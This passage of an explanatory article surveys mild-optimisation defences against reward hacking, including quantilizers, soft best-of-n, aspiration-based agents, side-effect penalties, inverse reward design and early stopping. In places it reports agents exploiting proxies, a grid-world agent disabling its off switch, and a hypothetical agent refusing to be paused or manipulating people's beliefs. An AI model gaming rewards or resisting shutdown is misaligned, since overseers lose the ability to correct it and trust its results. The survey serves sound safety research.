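| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
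| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Score well at video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers did better than the optimiser on all three tasks by the true measure. The paper's abstract also reports that they beat the other baselines, but in the detailed results they were somewhat worse than plain imitation at driving and pinball, although a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was much better at hopping. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small *q* also leaves little to learn from, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

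### Relatives in language models

A language model's usual outputs can serve as a trusted distribution, and best-of-*n* sampling already works much like a quantilizer. The chance that a particular response appears among *n* samples is at most *n* times its usual probability, so picking the highest-scoring sample can't make any response more than *n* times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* has the same limit. Gao and colleagues tested *n* up to 60,000, where this limit offers little protection, and their gold scores began to fall at a smaller *n*.

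Recent work makes the final choice partly random instead of always taking the highest-scoring option. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores. The researchers therefore tried *soft best-of-n* with 75 candidates, which picks one at random using weights that rise exponentially with the scores. They cite earlier studies in which this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking in language models.

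For example, suppose an overrated candidate scores 10, four sound ones score 9, and the rest score far lower. Ordinary best-of-*n* always picks the overrated one. Soft selection picks it about 40 per cent of the time if each extra point multiplies a candidate's weight by *e* (about 2.7). A quantilizer that chooses among the top five with equal probability picks it 20 per cent of the time. However, when the top score is accurate, the methods that protect more against overrated candidates also pass over the best candidate more often.

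### Aiming for a target

Unlike a quantilizer, which still favours higher scores, an *aspiration-based agent* aims for a target and gains nothing by exceeding it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for such agents. The designer names one or more quantities and a range of acceptable expected totals. For example, an instruction to buy fruit might ask for ten apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than €1 each.

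The agent first works out which totals it could still reach after each action. Suppose the target is between 9 and 11. Action A leads to totals between 13 and 20, and action B to totals between 0 and 7, so neither can meet the target alone. The agent can toss a coin to choose between them, then aim for 13 to 15 if it takes A, or 5 to 7 if it takes B. Averaged over the two outcomes, the total is between 9 and 11. The agent repeats this at every step, using the new target.

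Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets a target that can be met. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can never return to an earlier state, and that it has an exact model of how the world works. Few real tasks meet these conditions. They suggest that an agent could learn the necessary quantities by reinforcement learning, and report encouraging preliminary experiments with a single quantity.

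The target concerns the *expected* total, so it allows the same kind of gamble as a satisficer's threshold. An agent with a target of four buckets of water could pour 4,000 buckets one time in a thousand and none the rest of the time. Designers would have to rule out such gambles separately, for instance by making the agent favour actions that make the total less variable. They would also have to protect anything else they cared about, such as the furniture, because the target covers only the amount of water.

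An agent can usually meet a target in many ways, and it can use this freedom to behave more safely. Dima and colleagues propose that the agent should avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable, and stay close to what people normally do. They advise against minimising this potential unpredictability or the deviation from normal behaviour outright, since that would be another form of extreme optimisation. They haven't yet tested how well these criteria prevent harm.

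Choosing less greedily doesn't correct a flawed objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) considers an agent that only softly favours higher scores on a measure of people's power to pursue their own goals. Such an agent might sometimes refuse to let people pause it, or might manipulate their beliefs, when this would increase their total power by that measure. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, though many people would say it is.

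### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also subtract points when an agent changes the world more than its task requires. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain that an agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but one making an omelette should be free to break eggs. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points for breaking the vase or the eggs. It goes round the vase, because walking through it would save only 0.05 points' worth of time, but it still breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth a whole point.

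The penalty has to compare the world with some baseline, and the obvious choices create bad incentives.

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, as would have happened without the agent |
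| The world if the agent had done nothing on its last step | The agent may escape the penalty for effects that take time to appear |

Krakovna and colleagues use the third baseline and add a forecast of what would follow if the agent then did nothing. They also measure how large a change is, because a penalty based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. In a world with ten states, pushing a box into a corner might make four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.4, while pushing it sideways might make only one unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1.

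In small grid-based simulations, an agent using this combination did not interfere with the sushi, smash the rescued vase or push the box into a corner. The paper calls this a bare minimum for safety, since there may be other bad incentives it doesn't cover.

*Attainable utility preservation* generalises the idea. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of these changes, divided by the total the agent could score on the extra goals if it did nothing on that step, and multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of two extra goals, and an action would change these scores to 12 and 9. The changes add up to 3, which is 15 per cent of 20, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.1 points.

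The penalty covers increases as well as decreases because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue most goals. The method therefore directly addresses instrumental convergence. In one grid world, using five random goals in the penalty was enough to prevent side effects, although none of the goals described the side effect to avoid. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that disruptive actions affect many goals at once.

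The basic version still failed a test in which a switch turns the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. An extra goal might give a point for every step the agent stays on. With the discounting in these experiments, staying on indefinitely is worth 250 points, so the penalty for disabling the switch should reflect a change of about 250. But the penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. Waiting is therefore worth 249 points, and the penalty reflects a change of only one. Comparing with several steps of doing nothing captures the full change, if the comparison looks far enough ahead.

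Such a penalty could also miss other extreme outcomes. Because it is an average, if a plan ruins one of a hundred equally weighted goals and leaves the rest unchanged, the penalty is 1 per cent of the total, multiplied by λ. The penalty also measures what the *agent* can still do, so a plan that took away people's options but left the agent's alone might be penalised very little.

Setting λ is difficult. In these tests, finishing the task ended the episode and so reduced every extra goal to zero, which made the penalty equal to λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so the agent never finished if λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers, and adjusts the weight automatically. If the designers accept violations on 5 per cent of steps, each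 violation raises the weight 19 times as much as a step without one lowers it, so the two balance at one violation in 20. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rates closely matched the chosen targets. But someone has to notice each violation, and limiting the average rate gives little protection if a single violation could be catastrophic.

### Keeping to familiar examples

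A *conservative concept* includes only what closely resembles approved examples. The earlier example had eight kinds of object, five of them labelled. An ordinary learner guesses about the other three, while a conservative one excludes them. A conservative smile recogniser would reject molecular faces, because they are far smaller than any face in its examples.

The machine could still wire a normal-sized human face into a permanent smile. To prevent that, the concept has to cover how the machine produces the smile and what else that causes. Its measure of resemblance must also include the features that matter, because a poisoned meal may match the approved ones exactly if the examples record only appearance, taste and calories.

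*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar principle to best-of-*n* sampling. It trains a second model to recognise how typical a response is, and subtracts a penalty from the reward estimates of atypical responses. The method works if the penalty is small for typical responses and large enough to cancel the overestimate for atypical ones. To test whether the method generalises, the researchers trained the second model only on school-level maths problems, then tried it on harder maths and other kinds of reasoning.

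Conservatism of this kind excludes good surprises as well as bad ones, because an answer better than any in the examples may look as unfamiliar as a fake one. The loss may be small for a machine that makes ordinary meals, but it would be large for one built to discover new medicines.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designers want. The agent assumes that they chose the objective because it produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It then infers which true objectives would have led them to choose it.

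In the paper's example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that must cross land made up of grass and dirt paths. The robot later meets lava, which the designer hadn't considered. A robot that optimises the objective literally has no reason to avoid the lava, because the objective doesn't penalise crossing it. A cautious robot takes into account that the designer would have written the same objective whether lava was good, harmless or deadly, because the original setting had none. It therefore plans for the worst plausible case and goes round the lava.

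Uncertainty wouldn't be enough without this pessimism. A robot that maximises its expected score will still cross if it thinks harm is unlikely enough, just as a machine with doubts about the dopamine drip could still choose it. But a robot that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar may be able to do very little, because most real situations are new in some way.

The caution also fades as the system learns. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that people would hate a plan, and receives evidence that is three times as likely if they would approve of the plan as if they would hate it. The suspicion falls to 3.6 per cent, and two more such pieces of evidence reduce it to 0.4 per cent. This is how learning should work if the system is considering the right possibilities. But if every objective it considers omits the same vital thing, more evidence will only make it confident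 in one of those wrong objectives. It will then have no more reason to accept correction than any other maximiser.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

The remaining methods let the agent optimise for a while, then change course before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested changing the proxy repeatedly. As Neth describes it, their rule uses each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility an extra unit of resources would add if allocated to that attribute. At each stage, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. If compactness holds, the process converges to the best feasible state.

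In the recommendation system example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2 at (1, 1, 7, 7), while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of 1/14. Trading diversity for revenue leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raises true utility from 16 to 18. Engagement now has the highest sensitivity and well-being the lowest, so the next trade is well-being for engagement, which leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and raises true utility to its maximum of 20.

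To use the rule, designers must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility in every state. Neth objects that designers use proxies because they can't do this. The rule also requires them to keep the other attributes constant, including any they can't measure.

Neth's alternative, *chill optimisation*, requires only that designers notice whether things are getting better or worse. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop if true utility starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since true utility might fall from the first step. How much utility is lost before they stop depends on how often they check. If they checked the recommendation system only at (5, 5, 5, 5) and then at (7, 7, 1, 1), they would stop after losing all 4 points they had gained.

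Chill optimisation can fail if the harm appears late or, as with Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, suddenly. Designers may also blame the proxy for a decline that has another cause, or miss real harm because something else is improving. The system also has to let them stop it, and stopping helps only if they can repair the damage. Turner and colleagues designed their side-effect penalty partly because correcting an objective is useless once an agent has made the correct goal unattainable.

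Neth compares his approach to the *early stopping* method of Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2024), which determines when to stop training without observing true reward. The method represents each reward function as a direction in the space of possible behaviour. If designers know that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's, then any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can't lower true reward. As the agent reaches the limits of what it can do, it has to turn further away from the proxy's direction, and training stops when the next step would differ from that direction by more than 90° − θ.

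In the recommendation system, the angle between the proxy *A* + *B* and true utility is 45°. The system's first steps are within about 8° of the proxy's direction, and the angle reaches 45° at (5, 5, 5, 5), so a designer who knew the angle between the proxy and true utility would stop at the best state. A designer who guessed 60° would stop slightly early, with a true utility of 19.3, while one who guessed 10° would continue until true utility had fallen to 16.4. The rule therefore tolerates moderate errors, but the designer still has to estimate how far the proxy is from a true objective that nobody can write down.

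### Staying where the proxy works

Designers can often check whether a proxy is correlated with true reward under a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) start from this correlation and define reward hacking as optimisation that breaks it and leaves true reward lower than under the reference policy. To counter it, they penalise distance from the reference policy, measured by chi-squared (χ²) divergence. This is the sum of *P*²/*Q* over all outcomes, minus 1, where *P* and *Q* are an outcome's probabilities under the new and reference policies.

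χ² divergence rises sharply when a policy makes a rare outcome much more likely. The policy that got around the KL penalty raised the probability of a huge reward from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Its KL divergence is tiny, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million.

The correlation *r* also gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy and the proxy rises by *g*, true reward rises by at least (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same gain required a divergence of 4, the bound would be −0.25, so true reward could fall.

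Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy visits each situation, as well as what it does there, because small changes in behaviour can add up. A car that always steers one degree further left than normal behaves almost normally at each moment, but soon leaves the road. Laidlaw and colleagues report that a penalty based on this comparison reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including the training of language models on human feedback.

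Designers have to rate enough ordinary behaviour by its true value to estimate the correlation. They also need a good reference policy, because a guarantee of doing no worse than a bad one still allows bad outcomes.

### What restraint costs

These methods give up performance in different ways, so the best choice depends on the task.

| Method | What designers must supply | What the agent gives up |
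|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions or plans | Excellent actions that people rarely take |
| Aspiration-based agent | Suitable targets and a model of the world | Anything better than the target |
| Side-effect penalty | A baseline and a penalty weight | Useful changes that the penalty counts as disruption |
| Conservative concept | Approved examples that record the right features | Good options unlike the examples |
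| Inverse reward design | Plausible alternatives to the stated objective | Opportunities in unfamiliar situations |
| Changing the proxy | The value and cost of every attribute | Little, if the measurements are right |
| Chill optimisation | A timely sign that things are getting worse | Any gains beyond the first decline |
| Early stopping | A limit on the proxy's error | Gains that would have been safe, if the limit is too cautious |
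| χ² penalty | A reference policy and a measured correlation | Gains that require very unusual behaviour |

Too much caution can make a system useless. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when training included a penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because the agent learned that doing nothing useful was the easiest way to avoid penalties. The researchers recommend using the reward to get the agent to complete the task, and the penalty only to shape how it does so. This brings back the problem of choosing the weights, because an agent will accept any fixed penalty if the reward is large enough.

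Methods based on familiar behaviour suit routine work, where the top 10 per cent of human performance is very good. They offer much less for a task that people have never managed, such as finding the first cure for a disease. Methods that let an agent go beyond familiar behaviour depend on someone recognising harm in time, which is hardest when the agent's plans are new. A designer can combine both kinds of method, for example by quantilizing over plans and penalising those that would make the agent harder to stop. But a combination will still fail if a plan looks ordinary, leaves the agent's options unchanged and does its damage later.
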